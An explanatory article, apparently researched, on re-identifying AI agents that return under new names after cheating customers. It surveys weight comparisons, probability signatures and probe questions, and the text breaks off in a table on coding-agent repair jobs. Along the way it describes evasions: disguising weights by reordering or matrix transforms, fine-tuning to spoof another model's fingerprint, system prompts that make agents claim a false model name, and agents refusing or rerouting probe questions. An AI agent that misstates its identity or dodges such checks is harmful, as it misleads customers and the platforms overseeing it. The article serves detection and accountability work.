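# Re-identifying AI agents that return under new names, using fingerprints of their weights and behaviour

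## What a new name hides and what a fingerprint can link

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses each step of a task and acts through software tools, for instance by searching the web, running code or paying a bill. Some agents sell services on open marketplaces, where customers rate them. Re-identification means linking a newly named agent to a known model or agent using evidence other than what it declares about itself.

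Suppose an agent sells summaries of company accounts and over some months earns good ratings and larger orders. It then takes payment for a big batch and delivers invented figures. Customers rate it down to almost nothing, and the same afternoon it starts selling the same service under a new name with an empty record. Economists call this whitewashing, which means replacing a name that has a bad record with a new one to be treated as a newcomer. A person who changes name keeps a face, a legal record and a bank history, and has to rebuild a working life. But an agent's operator, the person or organisation that runs it and gains from what it does, can copy the whole program to a new account in minutes and loses only the ratings.

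*The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analysed the problem of people returning under new names on the early internet. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) extends the analysis to AI agents. A cheat may lose access altogether if a platform checks payment details or business credentials, but a bad rating may be most of the penalty if anyone can open an identity. Open registries already exist on a large scale. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted 173,473 registrations up to 13 May 2026 under ERC-8004, a standard for listing and rating agents on public blockchains. Faking or ruining a reputation under the standard cost a median of five and a half cents on Ethereum, and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base, the other two blockchains in the study.

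### Models, prompts and harnesses

A new name does not by itself change any of an agent's parts. The central part is the language model, which consists of its weights, billions of numbers set by training. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it uses its weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the operator can adjust settings, such as the temperature, that make unlikely tokens more or less frequent. Because of sampling, the same question can get different answers even when the probabilities stay the same.

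Those probabilities make a model recognisable. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked four models twenty times each to choose one African animal from a list of six. GPT-5.6 Luna chose the giraffe every time and Kimi K2.6 the lion every time. Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice, and Gemini 3.7 Flash chose the zebra 17 times and the lion three times. When asked which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa, all four models chose the lion in all twenty trials, so their answers did not distinguish them. A fingerprint is a measurable trait of a model's weights, outputs or actions that recurs and sets the model apart from others. Investigators store the fingerprint of a known model as a reference and compare new agents with it. In a closed-set test, they assume that the new agent runs one of the models on file, while in an open-set test they must also recognise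 when its model is not on file.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from a model's existing weights and changes them, usually with a much smaller body of text. It takes computing time and access to the weights. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in a minute without either, because it is just a standing text given to the model before each conversation (such as "You are a polite accounting assistant"). *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), which works from the OECD's definitions, counts the weights as part of the model but not the system prompt. A configuration is the combination of the exact weights, the system prompt and the sampling settings.

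The harness is the software that gives the model tools, carries out its actions and returns the results. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent in which the model may request a file, propose an edit and ask for a test run. The harness executes each step and returns the result, and the model then decides whether to revise the edit or stop. *SIA* (2026) counts the system prompt as part of the harness. For re-identification it helps to treat the two separately, because many unrelated operators can use the same harness software with their own prompts.

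### Five things a match can link

A match between a new agent and a known one can establish lineage, exact version, configuration, harness or operator.

Lineage is the descent of one model from another by fine-tuning, compression (storing the weights with fewer digits), merging (combining the weights of several models) or similar steps. For example, an operator who trains a free model further on legal contracts and publishes it under a new name has made a descendant. Lineage is easier to suspect than to show. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024), an early study of models that give the wrong name, lists the case of Yi-34B, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, which contained renamed tensors (blocks of weights) from Meta's LLaMA. The renamed tensors point to a borrowed design, but only a comparison of the weights can show whether the numbers inside them also descend from LLaMA's.

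A fingerprint may not identify a model's exact version, meaning one particular set of weights as opposed to its siblings and successors, because a change of configuration can leave the same trace as a change of version. *Forty Questions* (2026), which identifies models from one-word answers, found an endpoint (an address at which a provider serves a model) run by the model's own developer whose answers did not fit the release it advertised. The developer may have been serving a newer release under the older name, or it may have been serving the advertised weights with a fixed text of 12 tokens that the endpoint adds to every request.

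Two agents that share a base model and a system prompt are more closely linked than two that share only a base model. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, give the example of someone who talks to a scam bot on one social network and later meets another bot on a different one. They test whether the two conversations came from the same base model under the same system prompt, and treat a match as a good proxy for the same criminal organisation being behind both.

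Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, infer an agent's harness from how it hides passwords in a tool's output, how long it lets a command run and how it schedules the model's requests. They also describe a campaign in which the security company Palo Alto Networks identified the attacking agent's model as DeepSeek and its harness as Hermes Agent, because the attacker had left session logs and configuration files exposed.

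A cheated customer usually wants to find the operator. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based app studio behind more than 20 dating apps. In two weeks of April 2026, its network ran more than 4,700 AI personas, which talked with at least 25,000 people. This one operator used at least three models. Claude wrote the personas' messages, another company's small model suggested replies for hired workers to send, and an image model made the profile pictures. The traces that Anthropic published for others to look for were web domains, a network address and app package names, which are evidence about infrastructure rather than about any model.

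Wang and colleagues warn of model claims that "evidence at one level does not prove the others", and the same is true at every level up to the operator. A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning matches the parent model and all its descendants, so it cannot identify a specific version. Agents with identical weights may have entirely different prompts, and agents with identical prompts and harnesses may belong to strangers who used the same template. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, 98,702 agents had a usable description, but there were only 14,530 distinct texts, and the 50 most common covered 77.3% of those agents. One account linked to a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 agent identities at registration and transferred 6,909 of them to distinct addresses. One person can hold many addresses, but a shared template or registrar does not show that the same person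 controls them.

A failed match also doesn't prove that an agent is new. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes agents that keep their memory, code and unfinished work when their operators move them to another model, harness or server. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists such model swaps, along with clones, among the ways to escape reputation systems. If an operator returns with a new name and a new model, no test of the model will link them to the old name.

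A product may run on a different model from the one it names, without the customer knowing. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests for its Kimi models to Claude over ten days in 2026 and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. An investigator who used the service in those days to build a reference fingerprint for Kimi could have recorded Claude's instead. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints of unofficial resellers and found that one endpoint sold as GPT-4o-mini gave answers that looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

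### Fingerprints, planted marks and declared names

A fingerprint is a trait that nobody trained into a model so that others could recognise it, such as GPT-5.6 Luna's preference for giraffes. A planted mark is one that a developer trains in for later recognition, such as a fixed reply to a secret phrase. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey both in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* and find that researchers use the terms inconsistently. Some call the secret-reply technique "instructional fingerprinting" and others call it "backdoor watermarking". The distinction matters to an investigator because a mark has to be in place before the trouble starts, while a fingerprint can be used afterwards, even if the developer took no precautions. However, a fingerprint can only show that an identification is probable, and it can be spoofed by making one model show the fingerprint of another.

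Declared identity is what an agent or its operator states about the agent, such as in registry entries, certificates and self-descriptions. An ERC-8004 entry points to a file written by the agent's owner, which Xiong and colleagues call the agent's public "passport". Any links it gives to the agent's identities on other blockchains are unverified. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no address for a passport. A cryptographic signature is better evidence because it proves that the sender controls a certain key, but it doesn't show which model wrote the message. An operator who wants to escape a bad record can create a new key and a new entry.

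The easiest test is to ask the agent which model it runs. When asked directly, a model with no system prompt often names its maker correctly. Świstak (2026), in *Co jest po drugiej stronie, czyli jak rozpoznawać LLM-y?*, a Polish guide to recognising language models, got correct or nearly correct answers from most models this way. Among the exceptions, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B answered that it was Claude, and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 that it was Google's Gemini. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) had four reasoning models identify themselves in 320 trials. They gave the right family in 314 and the exact model in none.

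One suspected cause of the errors is distillation (training one model on another's outputs), which may also pass on the other model's name. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, through stories, puzzles and pictures, with up to three follow-up questions. Depending on the model, it gave a wrong identity as its own in 0% to 82% of conversations. The rate fell from 61% to 11% between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, and from 74% to 14% between Qwen 3.5 Plus and 3.6 Plus. Krishna and Jain designed the questions to trip models up, so ordinary conversation should produce fewer errors. But because the rate can change this much between neighbouring releases, an investigator cannot assume that one version's rate applies to the next.

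An agent may misstate its model by mistake, but deliberate deception is the bigger problem, because the operator of a whitewashed agent writes its system prompt and can choose the name it gives. Świstak got Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to give an invented name with the single line "Introduce yourself as super-llm made by świstak.codes". *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found both problems. DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of fresh conversations, and a system prompt of the kind a reseller might use made every substitute model give the advertised name. Pasquini and colleagues studied agents that attack computer systems and instructed six models to give a fake name. The declared names became less reliable for identifying the model, but the text the agents wrote still helped to identify it.

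In the experiments of *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026), agents that lost the system prompt holding their persona fell back on the model's default introduction, "I'm Claude, an AI assistant". A renamed agent that does this gives an investigator a lead, but the lead needs checking against other evidence because Qwen also tends to call itself Claude.

### What the investigator can reach

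The tests an investigator can run depend on their access to the agent. Liu and colleagues call access white-box when the weights are open, grey-box when some internal information is available, and black-box when the investigator can only ask the model questions. Pasquini and colleagues also consider a defender who cannot ask questions. They call observation passive when the observer does not control what the model reads, and blind when the observer sees only the effects of the agent's actions and none of its replies. A marketplace can buy from a suspect agent and question it at leisure, whereas the owner of a website the agent visits sees only the requests it sends.

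| What the investigator can reach | Where this happens | Kind of test it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both models are available as files | Direct comparison of the numbers |
| Token probabilities | The service returns probabilities along with its text | Comparison of the probabilities that two models give to the same tokens |
| Chosen questions | The investigator can converse with the agent or hire it | Questions that known models answer differently; a check for a planted mark, if the investigator knows the secret phrase |
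| Only the agent's own actions | The agent visits a website, shop or server | Comparison of its wording, choices and timing with records of known models and harnesses |

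## Comparing the weights when both models can be opened

An investigator who has both models as files can compare their weights without asking either model a question. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) began by writing out all the weights of each model as one long list of numbers and computing the cosine similarity of two such lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. Ten models built from Meta's LLaMA-7B, including Vicuna and a version with extensive further training in Chinese, all scored above 0.995 against it. Four models of the same size from separate training runs scored below 0.02.

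It is hard to train away a model's resemblance to its parent without damaging the model. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with a penalty for resembling the original, its results on standard benchmarks soon fell to the level of random guessing. But an operator can disguise a model without any training.

### Why identical models can have different files

Hidden units carry numbers between a model's layers, and their order in a file is arbitrary. In a tiny model with two hidden units, one matrix turns the input into the hidden units and a second matrix turns those into the output. Swapping the two units means swapping the columns of the first matrix and the rows of the second. In the table below, each pair of brackets holds one row of a matrix.

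| | First matrix | Second matrix | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | (1, 2), (2, −1) | (3, 1), (−1, 3) | (1, 7), (7, −1) |
| Hidden units swapped | (2, 1), (−1, 2) | (−1, 3), (3, 1) | (1, 7), (7, −1) |

The top left entry of the product is 1×3 + 2×(−1) = 1 in the original and 2×(−1) + 1×3 = 1 after the swap, which is the same sum in a different order. Real layers also apply a fixed function to the hidden units between the two matrices, but it acts on each unit separately, so the order still makes no difference. The two models give the same output for every input. Yet all eight positions in the file now hold a different number, and the cosine similarity of the two files is exactly 0, as if the models were unrelated.

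Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in a full-size model. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, they reordered the units throughout Llama-3.1-8B, and its similarity to the original file fell to 0.04. Direct comparison also fails when an operator removes units, because the numbers in the two files no longer line up.

### Products and spectra of the weights

To solve this problem, Zeng and colleagues proposed comparing products of matrices, which stay the same in the example above. The attention part of each layer determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. It uses a query matrix Q and a key matrix K, but only the product QKᵀ affects the result (the raised T means that rows and columns are swapped). An operator can disguise both matrices by replacing Q with QC and Kᵀ with C⁻¹Kᵀ, where C is any invertible matrix,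 but the product QCC⁻¹Kᵀ still equals QKᵀ.

Reordering the units that run through the whole model still shuffles the rows and columns of QKᵀ. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply it on both sides by X, the embeddings of a chosen set of tokens. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent a token. Embeddings are reordered in the same way, so the shuffling cancels in XQKᵀXᵀ. Two similar products cover the other matrices of the layer. Zeng and colleagues use only the last two layers and choose the rarest tokens in a large body of text, since later training changes those least. The ten descendants of LLaMA-7B scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on these products, and the four unrelated models scored at most 0.03.

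Whoever picks the tokens can rig this test. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) ran a search that repeatedly swapped tokens to make Llama2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look alike. After 100 rounds, the similarity of their fingerprints had risen from 28% to 95%, though neither model had changed. A rival on a marketplace could use the same method to make an honest newcomer look like a known cheat, so the marketplace or court should choose the tokens.

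Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by using the weights alone, without embeddings. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it stretches space along each of its main directions, and reordering rows or columns leaves them unchanged. The singular values of QKᵀ therefore stay the same under both disguises, as do the eigenvalues of QᵀK, a related set of numbers. The fingerprint is the 256 largest of each from each of the first eight layers, 4,096 numbers in all. The distance between two models is the sum of the differences between their numbers, and a distance below 24 counts as a match.

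Llama-2-7B-Chat was at a distance of 0.8 from Llama2-7B. CodeLlama-7B, trained on a further 500 billion tokens, was 12.7 away, and the nearest unrelated model, Mistral-7B, was 34.5 away. Zhang and colleagues chose the cut-off after seeing distances like these. The gap between related and unrelated models can be small, as a version of Llama2-7B cut down to 1.3 billion weights was 23.3 away. They also fine-tuned Llama2-7B to imitate the fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B. This made its text predictions useless, but it was still only about 6 from Llama and about 53 from Qwen.

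Three models that DeepSeek made by distilling its own R1 into Qwen and Llama models were at a distance of less than 5 from the models it had started with. A weight comparison therefore traces a model to the one whose weights it was built from, and doesn't match it to the one whose outputs it was trained on.

*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the fingerprint to eight numbers. The method measures how evenly the stretching done by each layer's gate matrix, which controls how much of each intermediate result passes through, is spread over the matrix's main directions. It then averages the results over eight groups of neighbouring layers. On 29 pairs of models, every related pair scored at least 0.91 and every unrelated pair at most 0.23. On a larger set of 120 pairs, a cut-off of 0.9 found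 90% of the related pairs but also matched 4.4% of the unrelated ones. A fingerprint this small is also easier to change on purpose. A targeted change to the gate matrices lowered a Qwen model's score to 0.89, just under the cut-off, while its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose by only 3%.

### Activations on the same inputs

Activations are the numbers a model computes inside its layers while it processes a text. To compare them, the investigator runs both models on the same texts and records their activations. *REEF* (2025) compares these with a measure called centered kernel alignment. For each model, the investigator calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of texts, then checks how well the two models' similarities agree. The order and number of hidden units don't matter, so models of different sizes can be compared.

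Tang and colleagues found that the measure gives high scores to unrelated models. Part of the cause is statistical, since two sets of random numbers scored 0.976 with 200 texts and 8,192 units. A corrected formula lowered this to 0.001, but seven separately trained models still scored between 0.61 and 0.80 against one another. The same seven designs with random weights averaged 0.46, which suggests that models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was closer to Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

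The scores also depend on the choice of texts. When Zhang and colleagues compared Llama2-7B with seven unrelated models, the scores were between 0.19 and 0.24 on TruthfulQA, a set of trick questions, and between 0.59 and 0.68 on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore wrongly flag all seven models as related on SST2 but none on TruthfulQA. On LeaFBench, a benchmark of 65 models, *REEF* found 62.7% of the related pairs at a 1% false positive rate, while the spectral distance of Zhang and colleagues found 97.9%.

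Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, borrow a technique from brain imaging. They run ten Wikipedia texts through each model and look for groups of units that become active together, 64 per model. The score measures how closely the best-matched pair of groups, one from each model, rise and fall together. CodeLlama-7B scored 0.92 against Llama2-7B-chat. Amber and OpenLLaMA-7B, which share Llama 2's design but were trained separately, scored 0.30 and 0.21. The score can also reveal a parent after a change of architecture. Solar-10.7B, whose developers extended Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48, scored 0.57 against it, while centered kernel alignment gave 0.32. However, Qwen1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.58 against each other. Liu and colleagues attribute this to shared lineage, but Tang and colleagues treat different Qwen generations as unrelated. A score in this range may therefore mean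 only that two models come from the same developer's series.

The method of Tang and colleagues follows how activations change from layer to layer. They run 200 texts through each model and record the activations at the last token of each text, once before the first layer and again after every layer. For each layer they compute three quantities:

- the size of the change that the layer makes, relative to the activations it received;
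- the difference between that relative size and the one for the layer before;
- the distance of the activations from their starting point.

All three depend only on lengths, which reordering does not affect. Tang and colleagues then subtract the average over all the texts, leaving only the differences between texts, and compare the two models at matching depths. They count a similarity of 0.5 or more as a match.

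### How the methods held up

Tang and colleagues tested their trajectory method against earlier ones on models that developers had modified in various ways. The table gives the similarity of each modified model to its source, so higher is better except in the last row. Quantization stores weights with fewer digits. AttnDiff, a 2026 method, compares how a model's attention shifts between prompts with conflicting meanings.

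| Modified model and its source | Weights directly | Invariant products | *REEF* | AttnDiff | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 370 million tokens: Vicuna-1.5-7B from Llama-2-7B | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning, 13 billion tokens: Chinese-Llama-2-7B from Llama-2-7B | 0.93 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning, 700 billion tokens: Llemma-7B from Llama-2-7B | 0.51 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
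| Pruning: Sheared-Llama-1.3B from Llama-2-7B | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Pruning: Sheared-Llama-2.7B from Llama-2-7B | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Quantization: Falcon3-7B | not possible | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Quantization: OLMo-2-7B | not possible | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Merging: EvoLLM-JP-7B, compared with WizardMath-7B-1.1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
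| Reordering: Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average for unrelated models | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Methods that compare weights almost never match unrelated models, but they miss related models that have changed a lot. Invariant products are unaffected by reordering but fail after heavy further training or pruning. They also failed on the quantized OLMo-2-7B, which is harder to explain, since the other two quantized models in the test scored 0.98 or more. Methods that compare activations tend to match unrelated models. With the cut-off at 0.5, *REEF* matched all 672 unrelated pairs and AttnDiff matched 71% of them. A stricter cut-off might solve this for AttnDiff, whose related pairs averaged 0.99. It would help less with *REEF*, which gives overlapping scores to related and unrelated pairs.

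Only the trajectory method classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs correctly. That is a good result, but the method's inventors ran the trial themselves, and it was fairly small, covering seven families of models with at most 14 billion weights. Scores also differ between laboratories. *REEF* reported 0.97 for Sheared-Llama-1.3B, but Tang and colleagues measured 0.57. The trial left out spectral fingerprints, but Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on several of the same models. The distance from Llama2-7B was 12.7 for Llemma-7B and 16.8 for Sheared-Llama-1.3B, and EvoLLM-JP-7B was about 2 from each of its three parents, all below the cut-off of 24. Their method and the others they tried all missed a model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama.

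Tang and colleagues also tested whether an operator who knows the trajectory method could train a model to evade it. On the attacker's test texts, the similarity dropped towards −1, but on the investigator's texts, which the attacker had not seen, it stayed above 0.5. Stronger attempts mostly damaged the model. The method's resistance to evasion therefore depends on keeping the investigator's texts secret, and a marketplace that used the same ones in every dispute would eventually leak them.

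A marketplace that wants references for many models also has to consider storage. A trajectory fingerprint of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights, takes up less than a fifth of a megabyte, while direct comparison requires keeping the whole file of about four terabytes. However, the fingerprint does little to distinguish versions of the same model. In the trial, all six fine-tuned descendants of Llama-2-7B scored above 0.999 against the original.

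### The signature in token probabilities

Some services return token probabilities that reveal information about the model's last layer, so an investigator who knows that layer can check a running service for a match without opening the model's file.

A model's last layer multiplies its final activations, a list of a few thousand numbers, by an output matrix to produce a score for each of the about a hundred thousand tokens in the vocabulary. Every list of scores is therefore a weighted sum of the same few thousand columns of the matrix. If a model had two final activations and three tokens, each output would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the outputs would lie on one plane, and a model with a different output matrix would have a different plane. In a real model, the plane becomes a subspace with a few thousand dimensions inside a space of a hundred thousand, and another model's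 output will almost never fall in it. Converting the scores to log probabilities subtracts the same amount from each score, which is easy to correct for.

In *Unveiling Hidden Model Fingerprints in API-protected LLMs*, Yang and Wu (2026) check whether a suspect's outputs lie in the subspace of a known model. They reconstruct a joint subspace from both models when the suspect was fine-tuned by a method that changes or adds only a few weights.

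Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use a second constraint in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. Just before the last layer, almost all current language models rescale their activations to a fixed length. The rescaled activations therefore lie on a sphere, or a circle in the small example, which the output matrix stretches and tilts. As a result, the small model's outputs lie on an ellipse within the plane, and a real model's outputs lie on an ellipsoid with thousands of dimensions. To test an output, the investigator reverses the stretching and checks whether the result has the right length.

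Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS. They first moved each model's outputs into the subspace of the others, so that only the ellipsoid could distinguish them. Each output was always closest to the ellipsoid of the model that produced it, by several orders of magnitude, and the probabilities from a single step were enough to identify the model. The test also separated the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it.

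The subspace is easy to fake, because anyone can work it out from a service's outputs. To fake the ellipsoid, someone must first fit it, and the work grows with the sixth power of the number of final activations. Finlayson and colleagues fitted one for a model with 64 activations. A model with 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as much work, although Finlayson and colleagues cannot rule out that someone will find a faster method.

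The investigator must know the last layer of the known model, which is public for open models and secret for closed ones. The suspect's service must also reveal probabilities for at least as many tokens as there are final activations. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's interface met this second condition indirectly, through a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. The test cannot be used on an agent that delivers only finished text or completed work. An operator who runs an open model can also remove the signature by training the last layer a little further, so Finlayson and colleagues do not count it as a fingerprint. The signature is most useful for showing that a service runs one exact version of a model, which the trajectory method could not do for the Llama 2 family.

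### Who can demand the weights

An operator who has dropped a name with a bad reputation has no reason to hand over the weights of the model behind the new name. Zhang and colleagues assume that a trusted verifier gets temporary access to both models during an investigation, after other evidence has raised suspicion. A marketplace could make such access a condition of selling there, and a court or regulator might be able to order it, but a customer who has lost money to the agent cannot compel it.

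Zeng and colleagues offer a way for an operator to give evidence about a model without releasing its weights. The operator publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes one set of weights without revealing them. It then publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a fingerprint was correctly computed from those weights and reveals nothing else about them. An image generator draws the fingerprint from the invariant products as a picture of a dog, so models with the same base produce similar dogs.

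An operator may still submit one model for inspection and run another. A marketplace could use the submitted model's last layer to check whether the live agent's probabilities lie on that model's ellipsoid, provided the agent reveals them. Finlayson and colleagues propose a scheme of this kind, in which the model's owner shares the ellipsoid with a trusted party as a secret key. However, many operators rent a model such as Claude through its developer's service and don't have the weights. Only the developer could inspect them, and they would be the same for every customer's agent that uses that model.

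## Questioning the new agent with chosen probes

An investigator who cannot get the weights can still question the agent by hiring it or by waiting for it to visit a service they control. The agent may name the wrong model when asked, so investigators use probes, which are questions or tasks that known models are likely to handle differently.

Most probing methods follow the same steps:

1. The investigator looks for probes on which models differ from one another but each model is consistent. "What is the capital of France?" is useless because every model says Paris. "Write a love poem" is little better, since the same model may write a different poem each time.
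2. They put each probe to every known model, usually many times, and store the results as references.
3. They put the same probes to the new agent.
4. They calculate how well its answers fit each reference.
5. They name the model that fits best or, in an open-set test, may conclude from a bad fit that the agent's model is not on file.

LLMmap, which Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese first posted in 2024, is an early method of this kind, and researchers often compare later ones with it. It sends an application eight fixed probes and passes the replies to an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers. A classifier then matches the list to one of the known models. When Wang and colleagues reran LLMmap, they collected the eight replies from each model under 20 configurations, so the classifier could learn which traits persist when the configuration changes. Some of the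 probes are prompt injections, messages that try to override an application's instructions. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) point out in *AdaptPrint* that the application's safety filter may block these messages.

### Multiple-choice questions about preferences

Websites use CAPTCHAs to keep out automated programs, but many agents can now solve them. CAPTA, the method of Yan and colleagues, replaces the puzzle with multiple-choice questions about preferences, such as which African animal the agent would choose. The agent answers and continues its task, and the website keeps the answers as evidence of which model the agent uses. Yan and colleagues present this as a danger, since a website that knows an agent's model can pick attacks that work on it. A marketplace could ask new agents the same questions.

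To find good questions, Yan and colleagues had two models write 275 candidates and seven models list possible answers to each. The questions on which the lists overlapped least ranked highest. A question's score is 1 minus the share of models that listed each answer, averaged over the answers. It is 0 if all seven models list the same answers (1 − 7/7) and 0.86 if no two models have an answer in common (1 − 1/7). Used one at a time, the top five questions identified the right one of the seven models 47% of the time, compared with 30% for the bottom five.

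A question can still fail because one answer is too popular. Yan and colleagues asked four models to choose a classic shape for the player tokens of a board game. All four chose "meeple", a small wooden figure of a person, in all 20 trials. With that option gone, six remained (shoe, cube, car, knight, thimble and cone), and the models' choices had almost nothing in common:

| Model | Favourite once "meeple" was gone | Other choices |
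|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Knight, 19 times in 20 | Cube, once |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Thimble, every time | None |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Cone, 19 times in 20 | Cube, once |
| Kimi K2.6 | Car, every time | None |

A question with 30 options has more than a billion possible subsets, too many to try. Yan and colleagues therefore let another language model propose which options to remove. They give it only anonymous numbers in place of the models and options, so it works from the pattern of choices rather than their meaning. After each removal they question the models again and keep the change if at least two of three measures of usefulness improve. Within 12 rounds, this raised the average accuracy of a single question from 47% to 67% across the 30 questions they kept. The accuracy of one question rose from 14.5% to 86.3%.

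### From answers to odds

For the references, Yan and colleagues put every question to each model about 50 times and count its choices. The raw counts would be risky to use as probabilities. Claude Sonnet 5 never chose the knight in 20 trials, but if its probability of doing so were set at zero, a single "knight" would rule it out for good, whatever the agent answered to all the other questions. They therefore add one to every count, a correction known as Laplace smoothing:

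estimated probability = (times the model chose the option + 1) ÷ (number of trials + number of options)

With 20 trials and six options, the probability that GPT-5.6 Luna answers "knight" is (19 + 1) ÷ (20 + 6) = 20/26, or 77%. For Claude Sonnet 5 it is (0 + 1) ÷ (20 + 6) = 1/26, or 4%. If a new agent answers "knight", this favours Luna over Claude by 20 to 1. The answer "cube" would favour Luna over Claude by only 2 to 1, and would not help to tell Luna from Gemini 3.7 Flash. The number of reference trials limits how strongly one answer can favour one model over another. With 50 trials, the odds are at most 51 to 1, which requires an option that one model always chose and the other never did.

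To combine several answers, CAPTA multiplies their probabilities under each model and picks the model with the largest product. In practice it adds the logarithms, which gives the same ranking and avoids tiny numbers. Two answers that each favour Luna by 20 to 1 together favour it by 400 to 1, and three by 8,000 to 1.

Multiplying is only correct if the answers are independent given the model, meaning that an investigator who already knew the model would learn nothing about one answer from the others. Suppose the new agent works for a chess club and its system prompt is full of chess. Almost any model might then choose the knight, and if the investigator asks three times, the answer may be "knight" each time. Multiplying gives 8,000 to 1 in favour of Luna, but all three answers come from the system prompt and reveal little about the model.

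Yan and colleagues observed such a shift in MiniMax M3. When they asked it to choose a museum exhibit, it most often chose the dinosaur. When it was looking up a flight, nine of its ten choices had to do with space. They recommend questions unrelated to the agent's task. A weather service can easily choose such questions because it knows why the agent has come, but a marketplace may not know what a newcomer's system prompt contains.

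### How accurate the preference questions were

In their main test, Yan and colleagues questioned 25 models from ten families directly rather than inside an agent. They identified the right model 91.7% of the time with five questions and 99.0% with ten. With 21 questions, accuracy was at least 99% for every model. Models from the same family were the hardest to tell apart. With ten questions, Grok 4.5 was misidentified as Grok 4.6 in 6.0% of its trials, and Grok 4.6 as Grok 4.5 in 4.6%.

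The questions were chosen using only seven of the 25 models, but the method identified the other 18 almost as well (98.8% against 99.7%). A marketplace could therefore add a new release to its file just by recording the model's answers to the same questions, which Yan and colleagues estimate would cost between $4.50 and $17.

Yan and colleagues then ran seven models inside four popular agents, OpenClaw, Hermes, Cline and DeepSeek Harness, and asked each for a weather report. None of the agents refused the questions. They used the same references for all four agents, and only had to decide between the seven models. Ten answers identified the right model 94.1% of the time, and thirty answers 99.7%. The weakest result was for Claude Sonnet 5 inside OpenClaw, at 67.1% with ten answers and 96.5% with thirty. OpenClaw adds a notice that outside content is untrusted, which they think may have changed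 the model's choices. If so, the notice affected many answers at once, and the likelihood calculation ignores common causes of this kind.

For the open-set test, Yan and colleagues removed some of the 25 models from the references and set a threshold that the best match had to reach. A stricter threshold catches more unknown models but also rejects more known ones. The table shows the results for 30 questions with 20 models in the references and five unknown.

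| Share of known models the threshold should reject | Unknown models recognised as unknown | Known models named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.7% | 98.6% |
| 5% | 89.9% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 94.5% | 89.8% |

At the middle threshold, the method still matched one in ten unfamiliar models to a model on file. In a whitewashing case this is the more harmful mistake, because it can throw suspicion on an honest newcomer. It also becomes more common as more models are added to the file. At the same threshold, Yan and colleagues recognised 97.9% of unknown models as unknown when only five were on file, since each one had fewer models to resemble by chance. A marketplace would want references for far more than 20 models. The models in this test also had no system prompt or harness, and either would probably make recognition harder.

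An operator who expects preference questions can tell the agent to refuse them or answer at random. Yan and colleagues suggest mixing them with real CAPTCHAs, which the agent must solve to continue. This helps only if the agent cannot tell the two apart, so they also suggest turning the preference questions into pictures and sound. A careful operator could still pass anything that looks like a test to a different model.

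### Repair jobs for coding agents

A coding agent's work reveals many small decisions, such as which files it opens and whether it tests a change. LIDAR, the method of Wang and colleagues, probes an agent with three small repair jobs, each in two versions. The second version keeps the job the same but changes one condition.

| Decision under study | The job | What changes in the second version |
|---|---|---|
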